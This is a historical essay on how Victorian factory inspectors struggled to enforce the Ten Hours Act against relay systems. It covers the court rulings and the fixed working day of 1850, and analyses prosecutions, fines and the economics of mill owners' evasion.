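The best surviving timetable of a false relay comes from a mill that Horner inspected on 8 March 1849. J. E. Elliot, a Scottish MP, read Horner's account of it to the Commons the following year, and Hansard printed it. Horner found that 213 of the mill's 335 young persons and women had begun work at six in the morning and were still there at half past seven in the evening.

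That is a span of thirteen and a half hours. Every worker had an hour and a half for meals, which left twelve hours, so the mill had to send each of the 213 workers off the premises for another two hours to stay within the law. It sent different workers out at different times.

| Time out, besides meals | Length | Hours of work left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 a.m. | 2 hours | 10 |
| 10.30 a.m. to noon | 1½ hours | 10½ |
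| 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 2 hours | 10 |
| 2 to 4 p.m. | 2 hours | 10 |
| 4 to 6 p.m. | 2 hours | 10 |

By Horner's times, four of the five groups worked exactly ten hours. The group that went out at half past ten worked ten and a half, which was illegal. Horner did not comment on this in the passage that Elliot read, so these workers may have had another half-hour off that he did not list, or he may have had the times slightly wrong. The mill may also have been overworking them.

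The other totals depend on when the mill stopped for dinner. Horner mentioned only breakfast, from eight to half past. He said that the absences came on top of the meals, and the law required all women and young persons to eat at the same time, so dinner could not have overlapped with any of the five absences. That leaves one to two as the only free hour in the middle of the day. If the mill stopped at noon instead, as many did, the workers who were out from eleven to one spent half of their "absence" at dinner and worked eleven hours. The passage does not give the size of each group, or any hours for the other 122 workers.

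Even this careful account by Horner, the most experienced inspector in the service, leaves one group apparently over the limit and doesn't settle whether another was. It also describes only the planned timetable, which Horner could learn from the mill's managers and workers. He reported in the same year that neither he nor his sub-inspectors had any way to be sure that a mill working by shifts kept to ten hours.

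In March 1850 Ashley read the Commons a letter about relays at Stalybridge, near Manchester, and refused to name its author. In the letter, dated March 1849, the author reported finding 335 young persons and women working by relays in one factory. It was probably the same mill, since the month and number match the earlier description, and the writer may well have been Horner himself. He wrote that the mill sent people out whatever the weather and however far away they lived. Some lived two miles off and could do nothing useful with an hour or two, so they wandered the streets. The manager of one of the mills spoke of the system with abhorrence because one of his own daughters had to work under it elsewhere.

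### Twenty-one half-hours

Suppose an inspector in 1849 suspected a mill of working one woman for more than ten hours a day. The mill could schedule her work within a fifteen-hour period. Meals took an hour and a half of that, leaving thirteen and a half hours, or 27 half-hours. She could lawfully work in any 20 of them.

Without reliable records, the inspector therefore had to see her at her machine in 21 half-hours of the same day. Even 21 would be enough only if each sighting counted as proof that she had worked the whole half-hour. If he saw her in only 20, he had no case, even though he had spent most of the day watching one worker.

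A single visit gave an inspector little evidence of whether a mill was overworking a woman. An inspector who arrived at a random moment outside meal times would find her at her machine 74 per cent of the time if she worked her lawful ten hours, 81 per cent if she worked eleven, and always if she worked every available minute. Her absence was weak evidence too, because the overlooker could say she was resting or at her dinner, though Hutchins and Harrison observe that the inspector might have very good reasons to doubt it.

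An inspector could try counting heads instead of following individuals. In a mill with 335 protected workers, ten hours each comes to 6,700 half-hours of work. If he counted the people in every room each half-hour and the day's total was higher than that, he would know that somebody had worked too long. But the count would still have taken him all day, and it would not have shown who that person was. Horner explained some years later that an inspector had to prove his case about the individual named in the complaint.

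The difficulty disappears when a single sighting can prove a breach. If no woman may work after six in the evening, an officer who sees one at her loom at a quarter past six has all the evidence he needs. He still has to get into the room before someone stops the engine, and after 1850 some owners posted lookouts to prevent that.

A limit on hours is harder to enforce when the law counts them over a longer period. The Ten Hours Act also limited women and young persons to 58 hours a week. To prove a breach of that limit by observation alone, an officer would have had to see the same woman at work in 117 half-hours of one week. Hutchins and Harrison write that a weekly limit had generally turned out to be "an illusory protection", and they were surprised to hear speakers at a meeting of the British Association in 1901 recommend one in place of a daily limit. Hansard records that in March 1900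 an MP named Trevelyan asked the Home Secretary to lay before the House extracts from the inspectors' old reports on relays, together with new reports on laundries and workshops. In those trades the law limited the number of hours but did not fix a matching period of the day, and inspectors were again having trouble.

Mills moved young workers from the spinning room to the weaving room during the day, and some workers went from one factory to another. An officer who watched the spinning room from morning to night would have seen only part of their day. If a woman worked seven hours in one mill and five in the next, both owners could show him an accurate register with no breach, although she had worked twelve hours. Elliot told the Commons that one of the inspectors' two main complaints against relays was that they found it impossible to stop women and young persons from working in several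 mills. Compute structuring is similar in that a developer splits computing work so that no recorded part reaches a threshold, even though the total does.

### "Living in the mill"

Horner asked people who ran mills whether more inspectors would solve the problem. By December 1848 he had a list of 65 manufacturers and 29 overlookers, all of whom said that no system of supervision could prevent extensive overwork if the law allowed relays.

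Ashley read three of the answers to the Commons in March 1850. An owner with more than a thousand workers had told Horner that, if allowed to work by relays, he could easily cheat him even "if you were actually living in the mill". A second man said that the Act would soon become "utterly abortive". A third, a manager, said: "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all". The online text of Hansard misplaces each quotation, putting it after the words that introduce the next speaker. Hutchins and Harrison confirm the correct speaker for the last one, which they took from Horner's own report. The report identifies him as the manager of one of the largest mills in Manchester.

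The owner's claim is the most interesting because it concerns an inspector stationed in the mill full-time, and the numbers make it plausible. In the mill that Horner saw in March 1849, a resident inspector following all 335 workers would have needed to recognise each one by sight and note where she was in each of the 27 half-hours, which comes to 9,045 observations a day. A mill with a thousand protected workers would have required 27,000. He could be in only one room at a time, and the overlookers would always know which room he was in.

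But the owner probably overstated his case. An inspector who lived in the mill could have picked three or four women in the morning and stayed near them until night. If the mill was overworking everyone, he would have caught it. The owner's best response would have been to find out which women the inspector was following and send them out on time, while still overworking the rest.

There are other reasons for caution about this testimony. Horner was campaigning against relays when he collected it, and nobody knows how many of the people he asked disagreed. Manufacturers who ran their mills for ten hours also stood to gain if Parliament stopped their competitors from running for thirteen. Still, the witnesses knew how mills worked better than any official did, and it did not flatter them to admit how easily people like themselves could cheat.

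The inspectors agreed with them. Horner concluded that if Parliament sanctioned relays, "no practical system of inspection" could prevent extensive fraud. His colleague Saunders wrote in his report for 1849 that only a uniform set of hours for everyone in the same class in the same mill would protect the workers effectively. In March 1850 he told Grey that relays and shifts were not common in his district, but that he expected other owners to turn to them unless Parliament changed the law.

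Ashley had said that evasions were utterly impossible to detect. Grey replied by citing Messrs Hopgood, a firm that the Blackburn magistrates had recently fined £70 on charges covering at least fifty cases of overwork. Eccles, the magistrate who gave the decision, had once strongly opposed the Factory Acts. The case shows that an inspector could sometimes prove overwork under the Ten Hours Act, but Grey did not say how the prosecution had proved it or whether the firm had used relays. Eccles remarked that the court would have hesitated to punish a breach of only a few minutes, so the firm's breaches were presumably much longer.

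### The relays at Hawick

Elliot had read out Horner's account of the mill to argue that relays did not have to work like that. He represented Roxburghshire, in the Scottish Borders, where the mills at Hawick ran by what he called a simple and plain system. Between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night, each set of workers left the mill once, for three or three and a half hours. The workers came back after their break, so these were not quite true relays, but the system had little in common with the five overlapping absences in Horner's account.

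James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, had approved of the system. He praised the owners for keeping on all their relay workers during a slump, at reduced hours and wages, so that none had to ask the parish for relief. Sir James Graham, who as Home Secretary had brought in the Act of 1844, told the Commons in March 1850 that he had heard no complaints about relays from Scotland or Ireland. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because mill workers everywhere had good reason not to complain.

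The system also supported jobs. Elliot presented petitions from the workers and masters of Hawick and Innerleithen, and another from 34 mill owners in four Border counties. In their petition, the workers warned that a ban would put a third of all relay workers out of work. The petition may not reflect their own views, since Hutchins and Harrison report that workers elsewhere who had signed petitions against the Ten Hours Act later said they had done so under threat of dismissal. But arithmetic gives a similar figure. A machine that ran for thirteen and a half hours with people who each worked ten needed 1.35 workers, and a machine that ran only for one worker's day needed one. Under a ban, mills would have needed about a quarter fewer relay workers.

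In the false relays of Lancashire, the owner often hired no one extra, because the women who stayed in covered for those who were out. A ban there would mostly have reduced his mill's running time. Elliot had another reason to think a ban would be much harder on his own district. English steam mills had made up for shorter hours by running their machines faster, but the Border mills depended on streams that flooded in wet weather and ran low in summer. Their owners had bought steam engines to fill the gaps, but coal was too expensive to rely on steam alone.

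In 1850, when the Commons considered the government's factory bill in committee, Elliot moved an amendment that would have applied something like the Hawick system everywhere. Women and young persons could still have worked their ten hours at any time from 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m., and could have worked in sets or relays, as long as each set was absent from the factory for at least three consecutive hours.

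An inspector would have found this much easier to check than the law as it stood, though still not easy. To show that a woman had not had three consecutive hours off in a fifteen-hour day, he needed to see her at work five times, at intervals of two and a half hours, rather than in 21 half-hours. Four sightings would not be enough, because they would divide the day into five gaps, at least one of which would be three hours or longer. But the first and last of the five sightings would be ten hours apart, so he would still have had to spend a long day at the mill or return to it repeatedly.

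Even then, someone would have had to add up each worker's hours to check the ten-hour limit. Out of fifteen hours, a three-hour absence and an hour and a half of meals left ten and a half hours of work, half an hour more than the law allowed, and the excess was greater if the worker took her dinner during the absence. She also had time to work in another mill during her three free hours. Elliot said that nobody had difficulty finding this out at Hawick, but Hawick was a small town, and it would hardly have been as easy in Manchester.

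The clause would have closed most of the gap if it had also made each mill post a list of the workers in each set and the hours that set had to be absent. An officer who found a woman at her machine during her set's three hours off would then have had immediate proof of a violation. The 1844 Act already required a notice of starting, stopping and meal times, so requiring a list was plausible. The list would have worked only if mills could not move workers between sets at will, and Elliot's amendment required neither lists nor fixed membership. The same remedy could have been applied to the five groups in Horner's mill.

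A member from the West Riding who had seconded Ashley's bill in March doubted that inspectors could monitor even two sets of workers. If a mill was open for fifteen hours, he said, an inspector would find it almost impossible to tell whether any one person had worked more than ten, even with a much larger staff. He was right about mills that kept no reliable list of who was in which set.

Grey opposed the amendment because it would legalise relays in every manufacturing town in the kingdom, when Parliament had passed the Ten Hours Act to give women and young people their evenings at home. However a mill arranged its sets, anyone who worked in the last hours of the lawful day would not get home until after half past eight. Grey's objection was not to the health effects of relays or the difficulty of checking the amendment, and he admitted that if all factories were as well regulated as those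 at Hawick, there would be no need for a law.

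## The courts, and the fixed working day that replaced the count of hours

The legal argument over relays was about section 26 of the 1844 Act, which counted everyone's hours from when the first child or young person in the mill began work. The inspectors took this to mean that everyone's hours also ended together. If the first girl started at six, the legal day of a woman who came in at ten ended when the girl's did. Owners who used relays thought the section only set when counting began, and that time a woman spent outside the mill did not use up any of her ten hours.

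The inspectors had good evidence of what the Act's framers wanted. In March 1850, according to Hansard, Ashley read the Commons a passage in which Horner said he knew "from positive knowledge" that the framers had meant to stop shifts. Graham, the Home Secretary, had asked the inspectors for a remedy while he was preparing the bill, and they had supplied one. In 1845 he had his under-secretary write to tell them that they were reading the Act correctly. Ashley also recalled that in 1844 he had twice carried an amendment to fix the working day from six to six. That helped him less, because the final Act kept the fifteen-hour day, and an opponent could answer that Parliament had considered a fixed day and left it out.

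Besides section 26, owners also tested the Act's rule on meal times. Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One*, which relies heavily on the inspectors' half-yearly reports for its account of these years, describes mills that worked people from nine in the morning to seven at night without a break (the online library Bibliomania reproduces the passage). The owners counted an hour before nine and half an hour after seven as the compulsory meal times, and argued that the Act allowed workers to eat breakfast at home. The government's lawyers replied that meals had to fall within the working day.

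### Magistrates who disagreed

The same lawyers also agreed with the inspectors that relays were illegal. Their opinion did not bind the magistrates, many of whom thought section 26 too loosely worded to support a conviction.

Employers meanwhile sent Grey, the Home Secretary, many petitions. On 5 August 1848 he issued a circular advising the inspectors not to prosecute an owner merely for using relays if they had no reason to believe that his young persons had worked longer than the law allowed. But relays hid overwork, so inspectors could not detect it in a relay mill. The policy would have been reasonable if they had had another way to detect it.

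Stuart allowed relays in Scotland. Hutchins and Harrison report that he did not deny they were illegal, but thought his colleagues' zeal for the letter of the law caused "a harshness unforeseen and unintended by the Legislature". The English inspectors answered that a Home Secretary had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament, and kept prosecuting.

The inspectors' success in prosecuting owners for working by relays depended on where they brought the case. Magistrates in the east and south of England generally supported them. In Lancashire, Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven magistrates' districts and won the support of the bench in only one case. By the spring of 1849 he thought it useless to bring any more, and reported that the clause was "no longer in force in my district". After the bench in one division had dismissed a case three times, he could do nothing to stop any factory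 there from working by relays. Owners also complained that one law held in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire, and that the law could change from one parish to the next.

Mill owners often sat on these benches. Marx tells the story of a cotton spinner named Eskrigge, of the firm of Kershaw, Leese & Co., who showed his district's inspector a plan for working his mill by relays. The inspector refused to approve it, and Eskrigge let the matter drop. A few months later another cotton spinner, Robinson, came before the Stockport magistrates for using an identical plan. Three of the four magistrates who heard the case were cotton spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge at once introduced the system in his own factory.

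Marx cites an inspectors' report of April 1849 for this story, and Hutchins and Harrison also describe benches of employers who dismissed Horner's complaints without giving a reason. But Marx was hostile to mill owners, and his suggestion that Robinson was Eskrigge's relative or stooge may only be a guess. According to Marx, the Stockport bench was illegal, because an Act of 1831 barred cotton-mill owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from hearing factory cases. The inspector Howell wrote that he longed for "a stipendiary magistrate" (a paid one). Failing that, he wanted Parliament to change the law to match the decisions.

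A paid magistrate might not have helped him much, because judges who owned no mills later came to the same conclusion as Eskrigge.

### *Ryder v Mills*

In February 1850 Grey told the Commons that he had wanted to settle the matter by legislation the year before. Hansard records that people with extreme opinions on both sides had objected because they preferred a ruling from a superior court. Horner therefore brought a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, before the Court of Exchequer, one of the four highest courts in England. The court ruled on 8 February.

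The judges had to decide whether an owner broke the law by working young persons and women in interrupted shifts when none of them worked more than ten hours in total. Baron Parke, who gave the judgment, said the court strongly conjectured that Parliament had meant to prohibit relays. But that conjecture was not enough to make the owner liable to punishment. For that, Parke said, "there must be words indicating plainly and clearly that it has done so", and he could not find them in the Act.

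This was defensible law, because a conviction under the Act carried a fine, and someone who faces punishment should be able to learn from the statute what it forbids. A mill owner could read section 26, but he could not be expected to know what Graham's under-secretary had written to the inspectors in 1845 or what Horner remembered about the drafting. Section 26 fixed when the count of hours began, but it did not require a worker's hours to be consecutive. Parliament could write that kind of rule when it wanted one, since section 36 of the same Act made all young persons and women take their meals at the same time.

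The inspectors' reading still made more sense if the aim was to stop overwork. On the owners' reading, it is hard to see what section 26 was for, because it would have started a woman's count of hours when somebody else began work but let the owner stop and restart the count whenever he sent her out. Parke's court accepted that this was probably not what Parliament wanted and left it to Parliament to correct.

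The ruling at least gave the whole country the same law. It also made relays safe for owners who had been afraid to use them, and Marx says that a crowd of them now took up the system. In March Lord Stanley presented petitions from many mill workers in Rochdale. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that relays had kept the Ten Hours Act from being carried out and that the judgment had helped to frustrate it further.

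### From six to six

Ashley first tried to restore the meaning everyone thought section 26 was meant to have. A conference of lawyers considered his clause and concluded that no single clause could do this without new rules about meals. Hutchins and Harrison do not give the lawyers' reasons, but the dispute over breakfast suggests one. A ban on interrupted work must allow breaks for meals, and an owner can call almost any interruption a meal unless the law also controls when people eat.

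The veteran campaigner Oastler did not accept that the task was so difficult. *Settlement of the Factory Question*, a July 1850 article in Reynolds Weekly Newspaper, printed part of a letter in which he put hostile questions to Ashley. In them he alleged that the barrister Isaac Butt had drafted two clauses containing no new matter, that lawyers had declared them effective, and that Ashley had rejected them anyway. No court ever tested Butt's clauses.

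Grey gave up on the wording of section 26 and shortened the day instead, because he did not think anyone could enforce a limit on hours while the lawful day remained fifteen hours long. Under the Act of 1850, women and young persons could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. These fixed times limited weekday work to ten and a half hours, so nobody had to add up a woman's hours to find out whether she had exceeded the limit.

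The new rule also limited the hours of a worker who went from one mill to another. She could add little to her day by taking a second job, because every mill in the district had to send her home by six or seven.

### The children left outside

The 1850 Act did not apply to children under thirteen, who could still work their six and a half hours at any time up to half past eight at night. An owner could therefore send the women home at six and use children to help the men for another two and a half hours. In July 1850 the inspectors counted 3,742 children working this way in 257 mills. Some may also have gone hungry. Marx points out that the 1844 Act required a break for children who worked in the morning but not for those who started after midday, so a child of eight could work from two until half past eight without stopping to eat.

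Ashley twice tried to bring children within the same twelve hours as everyone else. He lost the first vote by thirty and the second, on 14 June 1850, by 160 to 159. Hansard shows that the argument was mostly about men. Ashley said that children who had once gone home with their relatives would now have to walk two or three miles alone at night. Grey replied that two sets of children could together assist the men for thirteen and a half hours. Ashley's amendment would cut this to ten and a half, which he said would seriously restrict the use of machinery when trade was good. John Bright, the member for Manchester, predicted that thousands of children would lose their jobs, because the afternoon set would have only about four hours' work left. Edwards, the member for Halifax and a mill owner, said that hardly any healthy children in his district were out of work.

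Parliament closed the gap three years later. Lord Palmerston, by then Home Secretary, described children aged eight to twelve walking home in the dark, possibly alone and with snow on the ground. His Act of 1853 barred children from working before six in the morning or after six in the evening, without changing their total hours.

Palmerston's bill replaced a more radical one. J. M. Cobbett, the member for Oldham, had proposed returning to the ten-hour day and stopping the engines of every mill from half past five in the afternoon until six the next morning. The Short Time Committees, the workers' organisations that had campaigned for the Ten Hours Act, had for years demanded such a limit on the engines.

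This would have been the easiest rule to check, because an inspector who found an engine running after hours would not have had to identify a worker, establish her age or find out what she was doing there. It would also have stopped a fraud that the 1850 Act left possible. Horner reported in 1853 that men commonly worked twelve hours in the mills of Ashton, Stalybridge, Oldham and several other places, and that owners illegally kept young persons and women working among them after six. He suggested the narrower remedy of stopping the machinery for a short time before the protected workers arrived and again after they left.

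Limiting the hours that engines could run would also have limited men's working hours. Cobbett admitted that this was his purpose, and he had to withdraw his bill. When he tried again in 1855, the Commons voted by a majority of eight to refuse him leave to introduce a bill.

### What an inspector could prove in one visit

The table shows what an inspector could conclude from seeing one person at work on an ordinary weekday in a steam-powered mill with hours of six to six.

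| What he saw | After the court's ruling of February 1850 | Under the Act of 1850 | Under the Act of 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman at her loom at 5.40 a.m. | Lawful | Offence | Offence |
| The same woman at 3 p.m. | Lawful unless she had already worked ten hours | Lawful | Lawful |
| The same woman at 7.30 p.m. | Lawful unless she had already worked ten hours | Offence | Offence |
| A boy of ten, from the afternoon set, at 7.30 p.m. | Lawful | Lawful | Offence |
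| A man at 7.30 p.m. | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

A case at Barnoldswick, near Colne, shows the new rule at work. William Bracewell owned large cotton mills there, and Horner had already prosecuted him in June 1850. The following winter Jones, who had searched the mill at Earby with Horner, learned from an informant that Bracewell regularly started his young persons and women at half past five. The informant warned him to avoid the usual road, because people at the mill would hear that an inspector was coming while he was still miles away. Jones travelled overnight with police officers by a roundabout route and reached the neighbourhood at five. Lights soon appeared in the windows. He went in a little after half past five and found the machinery running, with young persons and women at work. According to Horner's account, printed in Hansard for the debate of July 1853, some ran away, but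 Jones took the names of several.

The inspector had his evidence within minutes, and no witness had to swear to the length of a working day. Two years earlier he would have learned almost nothing from the same visit, because work could then lawfully start at half past five.

Horner still had to take that evidence to court, and he laid 66 charges against Bracewell. Bracewell's attorney and a barrister from Manchester defended him so strenuously that the magistrates got through only five charges in six hours, convicting on four. The magistrates then adjourned for a fortnight, and the attorney offered £20 if Horner would drop the rest.

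The visit worked because Bracewell was stealing half an hour at a time. Horner explained in October 1851 that an owner could take the same half-hour in six five-minute pieces, one at each start and stop of the engine. An inspector might catch one, but Horner thought magistrates would convict only on proof of a systematic practice, which a single visit could not supply.

The 1844 Act should have helped, because it counted anyone found in a factory as employed there "unless the contrary shall be proved". Horner complained in 1859 that a dishonest owner could easily prove the contrary by stopping the engine when the inspector appeared.

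Water mills were another weak point in the law because they could still make up lost time. A woman at her machine in one at half past six might be working lawfully. Howell wanted Parliament to change this.

### The extra half-hour

Under the new fixed day, women and young persons worked half an hour longer each day from Monday to Friday and half an hour less on Saturday. Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act* quotes the factory inspector Cooke-Taylor, who says the week rose from 58 hours to 60. That added about a hundred hours a year, or ten of the old working days.

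Many workers felt that Ashley had betrayed them. *Reynolds* predicted that his name would "for ever stink in the nostrils of honest men". In the debate of 6 June 1850, also in Hansard, Edwards said he saw no reason for Ashley to have deserted the people who looked to him as their champion. Ashley replied that he had never considered himself their champion, only their friend, and had done what seemed best for them.

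Edwards objected that his constituents in Yorkshire, where few mills had used relays, had given up half an hour a day to cure an abuse found mostly in Lancashire. In 1853 Cobbett complained more broadly that the owners had broken the Act of 1847 and the workers had kept it, yet Parliament had made the workers bear the loss. He thought the fixed hours did not benefit them, since an owner who wanted to save on gaslight would choose much the same hours anyway.

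That was too harsh, since the owners who used relays had recently chosen very different hours. The inspectors described the Act more fairly in 1852, as a compromise in which workers gave up the ten-hour limit in return for one uniform time of starting and stopping. Horner thought it a good bargain, and in his report for the spring of 1853 he credited the Act with giving most mill workers time at last for their families and for "some mental improvement".

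Accounts differ on whether the workers had agreed to the bargain. Marx calls it a compromise between masters and men, while Cobbett said that the men strongly protested. Delegates of the Short Time Committees discussed it at the Cotton Tree Tavern in Manchester on 12 May 1850. They called the fixed day "most desirable to be obtained" and resolved to press for ten hours within it. If that failed, they would do nothing to endanger the bill, but they reserved the right to ask Parliament for the lost time later.

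The delegates had seen that the fixed day and the extra half-hour were separate questions. An inspector can enforce a day from six to half past five as easily as one from six to six, because in either case he only has to look at the clock. Lord John Manners proposed the half past five finish in June 1850, but the Act kept six o'clock. The extra half-hour helped to make the bill acceptable to mill owners but did not make the limit easier to check.

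### Honest relays, water mills and men

The fixed day also applied to owners whom nobody had accused of cheating. Elliot's constituents at Hawick had to give up their orderly relays along with everyone else. He told the Commons that a fixed starting time made little sense for a mill on a stream, because in winter no one could predict when the wheel would be free of ice. The right to make up lost time by working an extra hour a day, five days a week, would not recover what they lost.

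Grey regretted the inconvenience and suggested that Elliot propose a separate clause to exempt such mills, which Elliot said he would gladly do. Another Scottish member, Fergus, objected that nothing was worse than having different laws for different parts of the country. His objection was practical, since the uniform rule had come out of two years in which the law differed from parish to parish. But under that rule, a Hawick mill that had overworked nobody lost as much running time as a mill that had been cheating for years.

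The law still did not limit men's hours, but once all their helpers had to leave at six, most men had to stop too. Opponents had warned of this from the start. T. Egerton, the member for North Cheshire, told the Commons in June 1850 that if children could not stay to help the men, every mill in the country would have to stop after about ten hours. Joseph Hume called any such interference with labour most pernicious.

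W. J. Fox, then the member for Oldham, answered that the men would be delighted. He said a man who had to work fourteen hours or not at all was not selling his labour in a free market. The evidence mostly supports him on what the men wanted. Horner had questioned 10,270 of them, and 70 per cent preferred a ten-hour day even if it meant lower wages. Others evidently did not prefer it, since another member said that mills which ran longer could always choose the best workmen.

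Owners also did not respond to the limits by replacing women with men. Hutchins and Harrison report that women and girls over thirteen made up 55.9 per cent of textile workers in 1850 and 57 per cent in 1856, while the share of men fell slightly.

In laundries, workshops and non-textile factories, the old difficulty lasted for another half-century. In March 1900, Trevelyan asked for the inspectors' old and new reports on it. The Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, declined to reprint them, saying it was not usual to do so at public expense (Hansard, 1900).

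## Whether inspection changed what mill owners did

By 1853 an inspector could prove most breaches of the limits on hours by walking into a mill at the right moment, but this does not show that owners kept to the limits. Nobody counted the mills that complied, and the inspectors wrote mostly about those that did not. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, accepted that some people may obey a statute even if nobody enforces it, but added that "compliance is not measurable". For safety laws he suggested tracking fatal accidents instead, though he warned that their number also depends on medicine, machinery and how employers report deaths. There are no comparable figures for overwork, so historians have based their arguments largely on prosecutions.

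### What a conviction rate can show

In a 1984 article, the historian A. E. Peacock argued that prosecution under the early Factory Acts had succeeded. The more usual view, given on the UK Parliament website, is that the inspectorate was far too small for its 4,000 mills and that owners widely evaded the 1833 Act. Bartrip replied to Peacock in *Success or failure?* (1985), and the economist Clark Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). Peacock answered in *Factory Act Prosecutions: A Hidden Consensus?* (1985). In *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* (1999), Godfrey still found no consensus on whether magistrates had applied the Acts impartially.

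The inspectors chose which cases to bring, so their conviction rates are hard to interpret. Suppose owners commit a hundred offences. An inspector discovers thirty, prosecutes the ten with the best evidence and wins nine. His conviction rate is 90 per cent, but the courts have punished only 9 per cent of the offences. If the magistrates then become more hostile, he may drop his weaker cases and keep the same rate with fewer prosecutions. Horner did something like this in 1849, when he stopped bringing relay cases that the Lancashire benches were sure to dismiss.

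A high conviction rate would be good evidence against the claim that magistrates acquitted mill owners however strong the proof, but it would provide very little evidence of how many owners broke the law.

Godfrey's research on the Worsted Committee shows how much a conviction rate can depend on the evidence. The committee was an employers' body whose inspectors looked for wool and yarn that workers had taken home from the mill. Magistrates convicted in 82.4 per cent of its cases between 1844 and 1876, compared with a conviction rate of 64 per cent for simple larceny at Bradford in the late 1860s. Godfrey notes that the evidence against factory workers tended to be very strong, because inspectors often caught them with the material on them or hidden at home. Bias may also have raised the rate, since mill owners made up 80 per cent of the magistrates in Bradford and the neighbouring division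 of East Morley.

The wording of the offence also helped, because an Act of 1777 made it illegal merely to possess woollen or worsted goods of disputed ownership. An inspector who found yarn in a weaver's house therefore had little left to prove. This gave employers an advantage against their workers, and seventy years later Parliament gave factory inspectors a similar advantage against employers.

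### Promises before prosecution

Horner prosecuted many mill owners when he began work in Lancashire. In a letter of August 1836, he wrote that a great many people were violating the Act very grossly and that only "some good examples" would stop them. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, reports that Horner inspected 596 mills in his first five weeks there and started proceedings against 114 owners, or about one for every five mills.

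Even so, according to Martin, Horner and the other inspectors had an informal principle of prosecuting as little as possible. Horner freely admitted that he dealt with some offences by using his personal influence and getting owners to promise to improve. These included offences over age certificates and the posting of notices, which he thought either trivial or difficult to prove. He was more willing to prosecute over working hours, but only if persuasion was clearly useless or the owner had already broken his word.

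The number of prosecutions leaves out many offences that the inspectors knew about, as well as some of their successes. If an owner put up a missing notice after a warning from Horner, inspection had changed what he did, but no court recorded it. An owner who promised to put up the notice and then forgot also left no record, unless an officer went back to check.

Historians disagree about why the inspectors preferred persuasion. In the 1970s the sociologist W. G. Carson argued that officials came to treat breaches of the Acts as ordinary business conduct rather than crime, a process he called conventionalization. In a 1980 reassessment of this argument, Bartrip and P. T. Fenn put more weight on the constraints that inspectors worked under, such as small staffs and the difficulty of winning in court.

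Both have some support. Horner regularly ate with the leading manufacturers on his tours and sometimes stayed the night with them, which would have made it awkward to treat them as criminals. But Martin thinks Horner would probably have prosecuted more often if the law had had fewer loopholes, and he was willing to prosecute men he knew socially, including Henry Ashworth, a prominent Bolton manufacturer who belonged to the Manchester Statistical Society with him. In 1836 Ashworth had told the reformer Edwin Chadwick that Horner was imposing fines in every town and that even the most respectable owners did not escape.

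Horner took Ashworth's firm to court in June 1837 for many breaches of the Act, including employing children without age certificates. In Cawood's account of the hearing, the factory owners sat beside the four magistrates and made a public statement after the verdict. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others and imposed the minimum fine.

Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 for employing a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Ashworth admitted it. The magistrates agreed that Horner had proved the offence but acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent". They fined the child's father twenty shillings instead. Carson's description fits this bench better than it fits Horner. Other benches disagreed. In 1843 the Bury magistrates held the owners of a Heywood firm responsible for what their overlookers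 had done, and fined the firm twenty shillings.

### What a breach was worth

An owner who cared only about money would break the law whenever his gain exceeded the cost of a conviction multiplied by the chance of one. The surviving figures allow a rough calculation.

A mill that cut 20 minutes a day from the meal breaks of each of 300 protected workers would gain 100 hours of labour a day. Hutchins and Harrison give a weekly wage of 4s. 8d. for a child just old enough to work the full day, which is about 0.8d. an hour over a 69-hour week. At that rate the stolen time was worth 6s. 9d. a day, or about £100 a year.

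This estimate is probably too low, since women earned more than children of thirteen and the calculation leaves out what the owner gained by running his machinery longer. But a mill that paid by the piece would have paid for some of the extra work. One mill master put the value far higher. In an inspectors' report of the 1850s that Marx quotes in *Capital*, he told an inspector that ten minutes of overtime a day would be worth £1,000 a year to him. He did not explain the figure, and in the debates over working hours both sides chose assumptions about costs that suited their case.

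The table compares the £100 estimate with penalties firms paid. The two cases from 1863 come from part of an inspectors' report reproduced by The National Archives. The last column shows how long the mill in the example would have needed to recover each sum from stolen minutes.

| Case | Offence | Amount paid | Working days to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashworth's, Bolton, 1837 | Three counts, from charges that included missing certificates | £5 11s., including £2 11s. costs | 17 |
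| Hopgood, Blackburn, by March 1850 | At least fifty cases of overwork | £70 | 207 |
| Kirk, Burnley, 1863 | Two young persons without certificates | £4, including £1 costs | 12 |
| Harris, near Abergavenny, 1863 | Two young persons and two children at work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday | £1 14s., costs only | 5 |

In the last case the inspector withdrew the charge once Harris had paid the costs. In the Burnley case he withdrew one of the summonses on the same terms, because of the state of trade.

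Horner's 1836 campaign produced about one prosecution for every five mills, which puts the chance of being caught at roughly one in five. If every prosecution had ended in a conviction as costly as Ashworth's, the average mill could have expected to lose about £1 1s., or roughly three days' worth of stolen minutes. At those odds, a penalty would have had to exceed £500 to outweigh a gain of £100. The 1833 Act allowed fines of up to £20, so the maximum on all six charges against Ashworth would have come to only £120. Cawood also concludes that it was cheaper for the firm to pay the fine and go on employing the children.

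Some owners evidently made the same calculation. In the inspectors' report for October 1856, which Marx also quotes, the writer says that many owners "calculate upon the chance of not being found out". They could see from the fines others had paid that they would still profit even if an inspector caught them.

The calculation is crude, and it combines penalties for different offences with wages from a single period. It also treats every owner as indifferent to the law and to his reputation. Horner found owners in Lancashire, among them John Greg and Henry McConnell, who complied fully and ran model schools for their factory children, though they had little financial reason to.

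The fixed working day changed this calculation mainly by letting an inspector bring more charges after one visit. When Jones caught William Bracewell's mill working before six in the morning, Horner was able to lay 66 charges. Hopgood had paid at most £1 8s. a case, and at that rate 66 convictions would have cost Bracewell about £92. If each charge concerned a different worker, half an hour a day from all 66 was worth about £33 a year at the wage used above. Bracewell would then have lost money by cheating if Horner had won convictions on every charge about once every three years.

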